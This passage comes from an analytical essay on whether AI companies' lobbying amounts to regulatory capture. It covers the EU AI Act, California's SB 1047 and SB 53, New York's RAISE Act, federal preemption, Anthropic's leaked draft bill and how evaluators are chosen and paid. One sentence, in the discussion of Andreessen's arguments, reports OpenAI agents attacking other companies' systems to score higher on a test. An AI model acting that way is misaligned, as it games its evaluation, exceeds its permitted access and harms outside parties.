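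The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 included several changes OpenAI had proposed, and it left general-purpose systems out of the high-risk category. OpenAI said that policymakers had asked for its views in September 2022 and that the Act had changed a great deal since then, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*.

The European case meets part of the standard. OpenAI plainly wanted the change and acted to get it. It is less clear that OpenAI caused it, because two much larger companies wanted the same thing and many officials already thought that risk depends on how people use a system. The final Act also has a whole chapter on general-purpose models, including the systemic-risk duties, while the Commission's original 2021 proposal had no specific rules for them. The Act was therefore somewhat better for the companies than the 2022 drafts,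 but worse than the 2021 proposal.

Start-ups have lobbied for weaker rules too. Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed independently mentioned Mistral, a French AI company. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former senior French official, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from requirements of the AI Act. Other lobbying aimed to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise its compute threshold. These efforts were corrosive if they harmed the public, but they would have made it easier for new companies to enter the market.

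### SB 1047 before and after its amendments

Companies faced a stricter proposal in 2024, California's SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and, later, a yearly outside audit. Early versions would also have created a new state agency and let the attorney general sue a developer over poor safety practices before any harm occurred.

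Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would support the bill only if lawmakers amended it. It wanted the state to penalise companies whose carelessness led to a disaster rather than enforce detailed safety rules in advance, and it saw no need for the new agency. In August the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, dropped the agency and most of the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though the company was not certain.

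OpenAI still opposed the bill, arguing that safety rules for frontier models should come from the federal government and that the bill might drive companies out of California. Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many AI start-ups, also objected. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, said California should probably pass it.

The theory that established developers use regulation to keep out competitors predicts that they would support such a bill and that investors in start-ups would oppose it. The investors did oppose it, but so did three of the largest developers. Musk's support also fits the theory poorly, because xAI was barely a year old and trying to catch up.

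The August amendments are stronger evidence of influence than anything in the European case. Anthropic asked in writing for specific changes, and the legislature made several of them within weeks. It is debatable whether those changes moved the bill away from the public interest. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so the state might lock in bad ones. A critic could answer that penalties after a disaster come too late, particularly if the damage exceeds what the company can pay.

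Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, though smaller models used in risky settings might be just as dangerous. The companies that opposed the bill wanted this outcome, but several Democratic members of Congress and some academics had also asked for a veto.

### Positions on later state laws

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their 2025 report emphasised transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that approach. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, shortly before the legislature passed it. OpenAI did not endorse it, and in a letter to Newsom that August had asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Two trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, opposed the bill.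 After it passed, Meta called it a positive step.

Anthropic gave up little by endorsing SB 53, because it already published a safety framework. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which spares them new expense and forces competitors to adopt the same practices. However, the competitors bound by SB 53 are other large developers.

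New York's RAISE Act drew a more cautious response at first. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained in June 2025 that its definitions were too broad and that large fines for technical violations could endanger smaller companies. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, replied that it did not apply to small companies. Governor Hochul later secured an agreement to bring it closer to California's law, and Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support when she signed it that December.

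Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed SB 3444, an Illinois liability bill separate from the state's audit law. The bill would have protected a frontier developer from liability for very large harms if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Such protection reduces the burden on every developer it covers and does not keep new ones out.

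### Federal preemption

A federal law that displaces state laws could make regulation stricter or weaker, depending on what Congress puts in their place. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That spring, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, with no federal safety standard to replace the state rules. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. Amodei opposed the moratorium in The New York Times and called for a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

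The companies had a reasonable argument for a single national rule. Fifty different state laws would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies with few lawyers. This supports replacing state laws with a federal one, but not removing them without a replacement.

Later proposals paired preemption with federal duties. The draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar came close to agreeing on a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic held it up, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*, which relays a report by Punchbowl. Anthropic wanted the bill to require companies to disclose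 their systems' risks to the public, but it objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions.

| Proposal | In favour | Against, or seeking to weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal licensing, 2023 | OpenAI, Microsoft | IBM and Google (no new agency) |
| "High-risk" label for general-purpose AI in the EU, 2022–23 | None of the companies named here | OpenAI, Microsoft, Google |
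| SB 1047 as first written, 2024 | None of the companies named here | Anthropic (sought amendments), OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| SB 1047 as amended, 2024 | Musk; Anthropic, with reservations | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta | Anthropic |
| SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic | Chamber of Progress, Consumer Technology Association; OpenAI sought another way to comply |
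| RAISE Act as signed, 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Leading the Future, a campaign group |
| Illinois liability shield, 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed the RAISE Act only after lawmakers agreed to soften it, and Anthropic did the same with SB 1047. A company that wanted regulation mainly as a barrier to competitors would have had little reason to ask for those changes.

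### Lobbying budgets and campaign money

The companies best known for calling for AI regulation have spent relatively little on lobbying. From 2020 to early 2025, according to OpenSecrets, Meta spent $90.9 million lobbying the federal government, Amazon $84.5 million, Google $58.2 million and Microsoft $44.2 million. OpenAI spent $2.6 million and Anthropic $1.4 million. These totals cover every subject, from taxes to privacy, so they show how much access each company could afford, not how much it spent lobbying on AI.

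Election spending is easier to connect to AI. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main funders are Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. Other backers include the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity. The group favours a single, light national standard. Meta set up its own political committees for state elections and had put $65 million into them by early 2026.

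On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart. The group supports candidates who want AI safeguards and opposes preemption without a strong federal standard.

The two networks took opposite sides on Alex Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future chose him as its first target because he had sponsored the RAISE Act, and a committee linked to Public First Action spent $450,000 supporting him. By early 2026 the money raised for lighter rules was several times what Anthropic had given for stricter ones.

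Anthropic's donation could still be an investment in a barrier to entry, but the revenue thresholds in the laws Anthropic supports make it hard to explain how those laws would keep competitors out. The donors to Leading the Future are hard to classify as incumbents or entrants. Brockman helps run one of the largest developers, while Andreessen Horowitz has stakes in many small companies and some large ones.

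### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text, last edited on 29 September, with some of the penalties left blank. The text does not name Anthropic, but *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says a spokesperson confirmed that the bill was the company's and that it put the June framework into legislative form.

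The draft covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and sets a $500 million revenue threshold. The largest developers would have to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents within days. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine these developers and their models every 180 days. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

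*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. No other agency or official could suspend it.

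The draft would also override state rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, including the main parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States would keep their laws on matters such as child safety, privacy and civil rights.

### The safety advocates' objections

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. The draft lets evaluators certify themselves, while the FRONTIER Act would set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The rule against paying more for a favourable result would not prevent this, because a developer could still look for a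 more lenient evaluator after an unfavourable one.

The court procedure drew stronger criticism. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how an order blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

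The numerical test also leaves gaps. If a model were likely to help somebody injure 40 people, the government could not use this power. If a model had a 2 percent chance of contributing to 10,000 deaths, the expected toll would be 200, four times the limit, but a court might not regard the risk as imminent.

Critics also objected that only Congress could strengthen the draft's rules if they proved inadequate. The Commerce Department would have no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model, and state legislatures could no longer do either. Hashim did consider some of the draft's provisions an improvement on the FRONTIER Act, including those on security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research.

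### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft was a translation of the June framework for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. He said Anthropic still believed that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard. He promised to revise the wording so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply at length.

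Cimino said the power to block a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that the government could never use it. He also noted that the limits of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law, and accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them.

California's SB 53 and Anthropic's draft use those figures for different purposes, which weakens the comparison. SB 53 uses them to define the catastrophic risks that developers must assess and report on, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may intervene. A high figure in a reporting rule reduces what developers must assess and report, but in a rule on government intervention it may leave a dangerous model on the market.

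Cimino's concern about abuse is better supported. Mowshowitz says officials already took down Anthropic's Fable 5 first and argued about it afterwards, in an improvised way that damaged relations with American allies. He thinks the government should be able to do this, but would prefer a formal power that developers could quickly challenge in court. He and Hashim both think the draft put Anthropic's business interests first, which Hashim attributes partly to the company's experience of a capricious executive branch.

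Amodei went further than the draft in his second essay on pacing, published six weeks after the leak. He called for embedded evaluators and legal limits on the speed of development. Cimino had said that Anthropic was still working out whether it could turn the first essay's ideas into legislation. The second essay therefore shows that Amodei publicly favours stricter law, but not that Anthropic's lobbyists have asked Congress for it.

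### Why the draft points to corrosive capture

Anthropic's draft bill does not require government approval before release, restrict evaluations to a few licensed evaluators, or apply the full duties to start-ups. A company that wanted to keep competitors out would have written a different bill, perhaps with one of these provisions. Letting evaluators certify themselves would help newcomers by making evaluators easier to find. A company with just over $500 million in revenue would spend 0.8 percent of it on two evaluations a year at $2 million each.

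The weak blocking power would mainly benefit the leading AI companies, because the most capable models are the most likely to pose a risk large enough for the government to act. These companies would gain from a lighter burden on themselves rather than a heavier one on their rivals, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

However, the draft does not amount to capture by their standard. Anthropic clearly acted on purpose, but Congress has not passed the bill, so policy has not changed. Whether passing it would move policy away from the public interest depends partly on what it is compared with. The draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Compared with no federal frontier law, it would add duties nationwide, and its threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover many more models than the state laws do. But it would also remove state powers that might prove more useful than those duties.

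Some of Anthropic's requests do not fit the corrosive pattern either. It pressed senators for mandatory public disclosure, which a company interested only in a lighter regulatory burden would not have done.

### What policy experts saw

Wei and colleagues looked for capture more systematically. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with congressional staffers, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most interviewees were in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Two of the researchers then independently categorized the answers.

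Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those were sceptical. One said AI companies were not trying to use regulation to keep out competitors because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. The first reason is out of date because the leading developers now have large revenues, and the second is now the more convincing of the two.

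The experts most often described influence through ideas and information. Agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems lawmakers discuss and how, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and the selective release of information in 9. Officials' deference to people with technical or social status came up in 7. This deference resembles what Moss and Carpenter call cultural capture, in which officials come to share an industry's worldview and sincerely believe they are serving the public.

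Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The experts were a small group, chosen partly through referrals, and cannot represent everyone who works on the subject. The interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047. They are also less direct evidence than a letter to a governor or a leaked bill, because they record what observers believed about companies.

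### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to measure capture from news coverage in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. The mechanisms fall into five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate.

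Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared with one another. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the EU's final negotiations over the AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. A search had produced 24,629 results. The researchers narrowed these to 683 Reuters articles with relevant words in their titles, then to 181 by hand, and drew the sample from those.

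The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and none in 11 of the Reuters articles. The most common were influence over public debate and evasion of the law, which included disputed readings of copyright, privacy, labour and antitrust rules. Nearly half of the articles contained an argument that they thought companies or officials were using to justify capture. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of all articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 percent. Appeals to the national interest came third and competitiveness fourth, at 12 percent.

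All of these are arguments for less regulation, which matches what Wei and colleagues heard. But the method might easily miss the opposite strategy, because a company that wanted strict rules to exclude competitors would talk about safety, and a news story would seldom reveal the motive.

The counts also depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles that researchers had shared but only 3 percent of the Reuters sample. Officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24 percent of the shared articles and 5 percent of the Reuters sample. The shared articles were about regulation and capture to begin with and were not meant to be typical. Reuters may report little lobbying because most of it happens in private.

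Applying the categories took a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each of the 100 articles separately. Initially, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped any label they could not agree on. This makes the final list more careful, but another pair of readers might well have reached a different total.

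Many of the 249 instances would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. Birhane and colleagues include exaggerating what AI can do and breaking an existing privacy law, for example, but a company can do either without changing any policy. They say that their results do not show whether the mechanisms affected regulation, yet they conclude that capture is an emergency. Their evidence supports the more modest claim that news stories about AI policy often describe companies resisting or evading rules.

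## How critics and defenders of AI regulation use the capture charge

Opponents of AI regulation often accuse the leading developers of promoting strict rules to shut out competitors. Many supporters of regulation accuse the same companies of using talk of safety to keep the rules weak. Both sides call the behavior they allege regulatory capture. The companies' lobbying since 2023 fits the second accusation better, but either could be true of a particular provision.

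### The charge that safety rules create a cartel

The best-known version of the charge is in *Why AI Will Save the World*, where Marc Andreessen (2023), a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied the story of the bootleggers and Baptists to AI. In his account, the Baptists sincerely fear a catastrophe, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of "government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source developers. He added that some apparent Baptists are really bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to attack AI. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the argument in a podcast interview.

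Andreessen's main evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act. He wrote that the banks that were too big to fail in 2008 are now much larger. McCune (2025) adds in *The Precautionary Empire*, an essay on the firm's website, that more than a thousand community banks have closed since the law passed. But the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, so some of those community banks would probably have closed anyway. The growth of the largest banks also does not prove Andreessen's allegation that they bent the law to their advantage.

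McCune calls regulation a moat that protects established companies, and names New York's RAISE Act among the bills that could create barriers for AI developers. The warning applies poorly to the final version of the act, whose revenue threshold limits the burden on smaller developers.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He also mainly blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. He was responding to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei also rejected the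 accusation, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025).

A company could agree with the administration on most subjects and still want a barrier to entry, so such agreement does not answer the capture charge. The terms of the laws are better evidence against it. California's SB 53, for example, which Anthropic had endorsed a month earlier, exempts start-ups from its main requirements.

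Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that incumbents often write AI regulation. R Street's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* says that lawmakers who lack expertise turn for help to the companies they want to regulate.

In a longer article, the R Street Institute accepts that many safety advocates are sincere but expects established companies to use the advocates' concerns to raise their rivals' costs. It argues that AI companies have a reason to seek protection because competition is fierce: five or six of them have taken turns at the frontier, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. These figures also suggest that no barrier to entry had worked by the time the article was written.

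Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir, made the capture charge in September 2026 even though he invests in Anthropic. He called what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing "very dangerous" and said it could give an oligopoly control of policy, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). He objected to people close to the two companies funding groups that campaign for stricter rules. His stake makes the charge more credible, because he would share in any profits that a barrier brought Anthropic. But he also invests in other technology companies, which might prefer lighter rules.

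In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf (2025) defines capture as the use of economic or political power to turn regulations into a source of unjust enrichment. He argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, examines the injustices that captured rules could create and criticises several proposals for preventing them. By his definition, a company that profits from a fair rule has not captured it, so a critic has to show that the gain is unjust.

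### The charge that safety talk keeps rules weak

Critics on the left also distrust the companies' motives, but they expect the result to be too little regulation. Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use protective technologies to influence the law. Some of these technologies help a company avoid the costs of existing rules. End-to-end encryption, for example, protects users' messages and spares the company the expense of handling official requests for messages it cannot read.

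Other technologies help shape future rules. A company that develops the tests for dangerous abilities becomes an authority on them, which strengthens its case for voluntary commitments instead of legal duties. It can also argue that the tests are too immature for a law to rely on. Yew and Judge cite Amodei's 2024 response to SB 1047, in which he gave the "nascency" of the science as a reason not to pass overly prescriptive laws too early.

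Yew and Judge do not claim that these technologies fail to protect people. A strategy of delay is also hard to distinguish from an honest belief that the science is immature, because a company would say the same thing in either case. Its later statements are better evidence. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks had become clear enough for binding regulation, including a government power to block unsafe models. A company interested only in delay would have had little reason to say this. However, the weak blocking power in the draft bill that Anthropic circulated a few months later partly supports Yew and Judge's suspicion.

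The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly writes that the government had come to rely on the industry's expertise to oversee AI, but much of the industry fought SB 1047, California's proposal for binding requirements. Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025) go further in *AI Policy for Whom?* and propose an explicitly anti-capitalist AI policy. A market with many start-ups might satisfy Andreessen but not them, because they want democratic control of the technology.

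### From a company's motive to a rule's merit

The argument against strict AI rules, in the form that depends on motive, runs roughly as follows:

1. Strict safety rules cost newcomers more than established developers.
2. Established developers support such rules.
3. They do so because the rules would hold back newcomers.
4. A rule that companies support for this reason does not serve the public.
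5. Lawmakers should therefore reject strict safety rules.

Whether newcomers bear more of the cost depends on the rule, and the American state laws place most of the cost on large companies. Established developers have supported some strict rules and fought others. Even when they support a rule that would hurt newcomers, they may do so because they believe in it or want to head off a stricter one.

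Even if a rule's supporters have selfish motives, it doesn't follow that the rule is bad. A Sunday closing law may be worth having even if some of its supporters are bootleggers who profit from it.

A selfish motive makes a company's support less informative. Suppose a legislator thinks a proposed rule has a 60 percent chance of being worthwhile, and then learns that a leading developer supports it. If the developer is equally likely to support good and bad rules, the legislator should stay at 60 percent. If it supports 80 percent of bad rules but only 50 percent of good ones, the chance falls to 48 percent. Critics therefore need evidence that developers prefer worse rules, not just that they prefer profitable ones.

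The same reasoning applies to the critics. Andreessen and Sacks are both venture capitalists, but their objections to a rule may be correct even if their investments would benefit from its defeat. Defenders of regulation make the opposite mistake if they treat the industry's opposition as proof that a bill is good. Several large developers opposed SB 1047, which is evidence that they did not expect it to protect them, but a bill can be bad for large developers and for everyone else too.

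During the 2023 AI summit in Britain, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* argued more modestly that not every safety rule is capture and that challengers were also asking the government to intervene. Challengers have no established position to protect, so their support weakens the charge of capture, though they might hope a rule will slow the leaders down.

Andreessen conceded that attacking people's motives was not enough. He also argued that an AI system cannot decide to kill people because it is only code, with no goals of its own, and that predictions of such a disaster are untestable. His case against regulation depends much more on this argument than on his claim about bootleggers. Rules against that danger have no benefits if he is right and may be worth having if he is wrong, whether or not any company profits from them.

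Andreessen's argument does not cover people who use AI to build weapons or attack computers, which they can do whether or not the model has goals. His claim that people control the technology is also hard to reconcile with the OpenAI agents that attacked other companies' systems to score higher on a test.

The R Street Institute's version of the capture charge doesn't depend on bad motives, because it predicts that politics will distort safety rules even if everyone is sincere. But a distorted rule is worse than no rule only if it does more harm than it prevents. The article recommends private governance "regardless of the actual magnitude" of the risks, so it doesn't account for how much harm the rules could prevent.

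### Finding the provisions that protect incumbents

The capture charge is more useful against particular provisions than against a whole law. Lawmakers can often achieve the same safety in several ways, some of which are harder on newcomers. If a provision adds nothing to safety and mainly keeps rivals out, an incumbent's request for it is good evidence of an anti-competitive purpose. Lawmakers can then remove that provision and keep the rest of the law.

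Suppose a bill requires developers to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and an established developer proposes two additions: testers must try to defeat the model's safeguards, and evaluators must have five years' experience with frontier models. The first addition makes testing more expensive but finds dangers that a simpler test would miss. The second leaves developers with a handful of evaluators, most of whom already work for the leading developers. The established developer may profit from both additions, but only the experience requirement should be dropped, because a test of competence could ensure the same quality.

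Thierer's point about authorship matters most for details like these, because a legislator without technical staff may not see the difference. The R Street Institute warns that companies can use their knowledge to shape legal definitions that shift costs onto others. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, with funding independent of the industry.

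Close reading can also reveal provisions that weaken a law, such as the one-sided instructions to judges in Anthropic's draft bill.

### Old risks and new ones

Some critics of strict AI limits argue that the limits must be protecting incumbents rather than safety, because society tolerates much larger risks from older technologies. Cars kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States. If a regulator allowed an AI model only a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing a thousand deaths, the expected toll would be one death every thousand years.

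The comparison with cars does not support this conclusion, because carmakers gain nothing from limits on AI models. Unequal limits protect an incumbent only if the new product could replace the old one, as e-cigarettes can replace cigarettes. A new AI model might replace an older model or a human professional. The consistency argument would succeed if, for example, doctors misdiagnosed 50 of every 1,000 patients, an AI system misdiagnosed 10, and the regulator allowed AI systems at most 1. The limit would keep the system off the market and protect the doctors' income, and 40 more patients per 1,000 would be misdiagnosed than if the system were used.

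Catastrophic risks are different because one disaster could kill many people before anyone could respond. Car crashes happen separately, so governments can observe the toll and adjust the rules. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of killing 100 million people, the expected toll would be 100,000 deaths a year, more than twice the toll from American car crashes. People who expect a disaster of this size may think a limit is lax even if it looks absurdly severe to those who expect small accidents. Consent also matters, because drivers accept some risk for the benefits of driving, while most victims of an engineered pandemic would have had no choice.

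Consistency can also be a reason for stricter AI rules. Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if their makers are careless. He wants AI models to undergo technical testing, as aircraft do. If the comparison is sound, it is inconsistent to require approval for a new aircraft but not for a frontier model.

Even when unequal treatment is unjustified, the stricter limit may be the right one. A government can treat an old model and a new one equally by tightening the rule for the old one or loosening it for the new one. Suppose each has a 2-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster, and the law limits new models to 1 in 10,000 but exempts the old one. If the government exempts both, the combined risk is about 4 in 10,000. If it makes both meet the limit, they can still compete, and the combined risk is about 2 in 10,000, the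 same as from the old model alone.

Tightening the rule for the old model is better only if its developer can meet the limit at a reasonable cost. It is also harder politically, because existing companies and their customers will resist. But lawmakers can use the proposal to test an incumbent's sincerity by asking a developer that wants a strict limit on new models whether it would accept the same limit on the models it already sells.

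Anthropic has partly accepted this principle. The safeguards its framework offers lawmakers include a rule holding all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards. The framework would also let the government restrict models already on the market in extreme cases.

### Remedies for unequal costs

Size exemptions address fixed compliance costs, but a small developer's model may still be dangerous. Ball expects any expensive AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. At that rate, a model that costs $140 million to train now would cost $14 million in a year and $1.4 million in two. Companies far below the revenue thresholds could then afford to train it. According to an article on Mondaq, thresholds based on training cost may also overlook cheaper models that are still capable.

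Lawmakers could exempt small companies from reports and audits but still require them to run a short test for the most dangerous abilities. Ball prefers to regulate companies instead of individual models, partly because developers update their models almost every week. Regulators could then examine all of a company's models and its safety practices together, but they might overlook a newcomer until it had trained something dangerous.

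Phased duties reduce the sudden cost of crossing a threshold. A law might require a safety framework at $500 million in revenue and a yearly audit at $1 billion. But a model's danger does not rise in proportion to its developer's revenue. The company may also have more political influence by the time the later duties apply, and could use it to lobby for a delay.

Subsidised testing lowers a newcomer's costs without lowering the safety standard. But taxpayers then pay part of the cost of making a private product safe. If the tests are free, developers may also submit models with little chance of passing, which lengthens the queue for everyone else. Charging applicants a small share of the cost would discourage this.

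### Equal rules for existing models and expiry dates

Applying the same rules to existing models removes the advantage of reaching the market first, but it could slow newcomers if evaluators are scarce. In the earlier example, four teams could complete 24 evaluations a year. If five leading developers each still sold four older models, testing them all would take 20 of those evaluations. Regulators could test the most capable older models first and set later deadlines for the rest. Withdrawing an old model would also hurt customers who had built software around it.

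An expiry date on an exemption spreads out this work and still ends the incumbents' advantage. But developers may sell the old model heavily until the deadline, so the date has to be early enough to limit that advantage.

Lawmakers can also make a whole law expire unless they renew it, which lets them discard barriers that no longer serve a purpose. But every renewal gives incumbents another chance to lobby, and a law that has prevented disasters may look unnecessary because none have happened. Anthropic suggests the milder step of having an agency review, at least once a year, which developers the law covers.

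### Choosing and paying evaluators

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. Suppose four evaluators each have an independent 30 percent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. A developer that tries all four and reports only the best result has a 76 percent chance of getting a pass. If the regulator assigns one evaluator at random, the chance is 30 percent. Shopping around favours large developers, because they can more easily afford repeated evaluations. Requiring developers to disclose every result would also make shopping around harder.

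Random assignment may give a developer an evaluator with the wrong expertise, or one that also works for a competitor. Anthropic's framework would forbid evaluators from copying or disclosing confidential information. Evaluators would also have to certify their independence, which could include disclosing their funding, shareholdings and board positions.

Licensing would let a regulator enforce these duties by threatening to withdraw an evaluator's licence. But, as with occupational licensing, firms that already have licences may ask for requirements that keep others out.

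Pooled funding makes an evaluator less dependent on its clients, because all developers pay into a common fund and the evaluator does not lose its fee by failing one developer's model. But the largest developers would probably supply most of the money, and could press for a smaller budget if they disliked the results. Setting contributions in law for several years at a time would reduce that pressure.

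Anthropic also suggests cooling-off periods between jobs, which could stop evaluators from going straight to work for a developer and so reduce the temptation to please a future employer. But few people have the necessary skills, and some might refuse to become evaluators if they had to wait a long time before taking a better-paid job.

### Competing private regulators

Several proposals would make regulators compete. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments decide what regulation must achieve and license private regulators to achieve it. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the government would audit the results. Gillian Hadfield teaches at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark wrote the post that drew Sacks's accusation. They argue that governments struggle to write technical rules for AI, while industry standards bodies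 are not accountable to voters.

Competition among regulators could help newcomers if some regulators developed cheaper methods for small companies. But it could also reward lenient regulators, and established developers might shift their lobbying to the agency that issues the licences. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not work in every circumstance.

Under Ball's voluntary version, a developer that met a private body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The government would authorise and oversee several competing bodies, with safeguards against their lowering standards to attract developers.

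The legal protection could itself favour established companies. Suppose certification costs $2 million a year and saves a developer 1 percent of its revenue in expected legal costs. A company with $1 billion in revenue would save $10 million and opt in. A company with $20 million would save only $200,000, so it would stay out and remain exposed to lawsuits.

The R Street Institute would rely more on private governance. It expects customers to abandon unreliable certifiers, and points to insurers and credit-rating agencies as models. Rating agencies are an awkward example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they took fees from the companies that issued mortgage securities and gave top ratings to securities that later failed. Customers also have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. A company that uses an AI model for bookkeeping loses nothing directly if a criminal uses the same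 model to attack a hospital.

How governments pay private regulators also affects how careful those regulators are. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which regulators decide how much to invest in detecting unsafe behaviour, and AI companies observe that decision before choosing how safely to act. In this model, paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch discourages careful regulation. Companies behave safely when they know their regulator is careful, so a careful regulator catches nobody and earns no bounty.

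Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays every regulator except those it discovers have missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. In a simplified version, careful regulation costs 1 and lax regulation costs nothing. Companies behave unsafely only under a lax regulator, which never catches them.

| How the government pays | Careful regulator's profit | Lax regulator's profit |
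|---|---|---|
| 3 to every regulator | 2 | 3 |
| 3 for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| 3 unless the government discovers a failure, and it discovers all of them | 2 | 0 |
| The same, but it discovers one failure in five | 2 | 2.4 on average |

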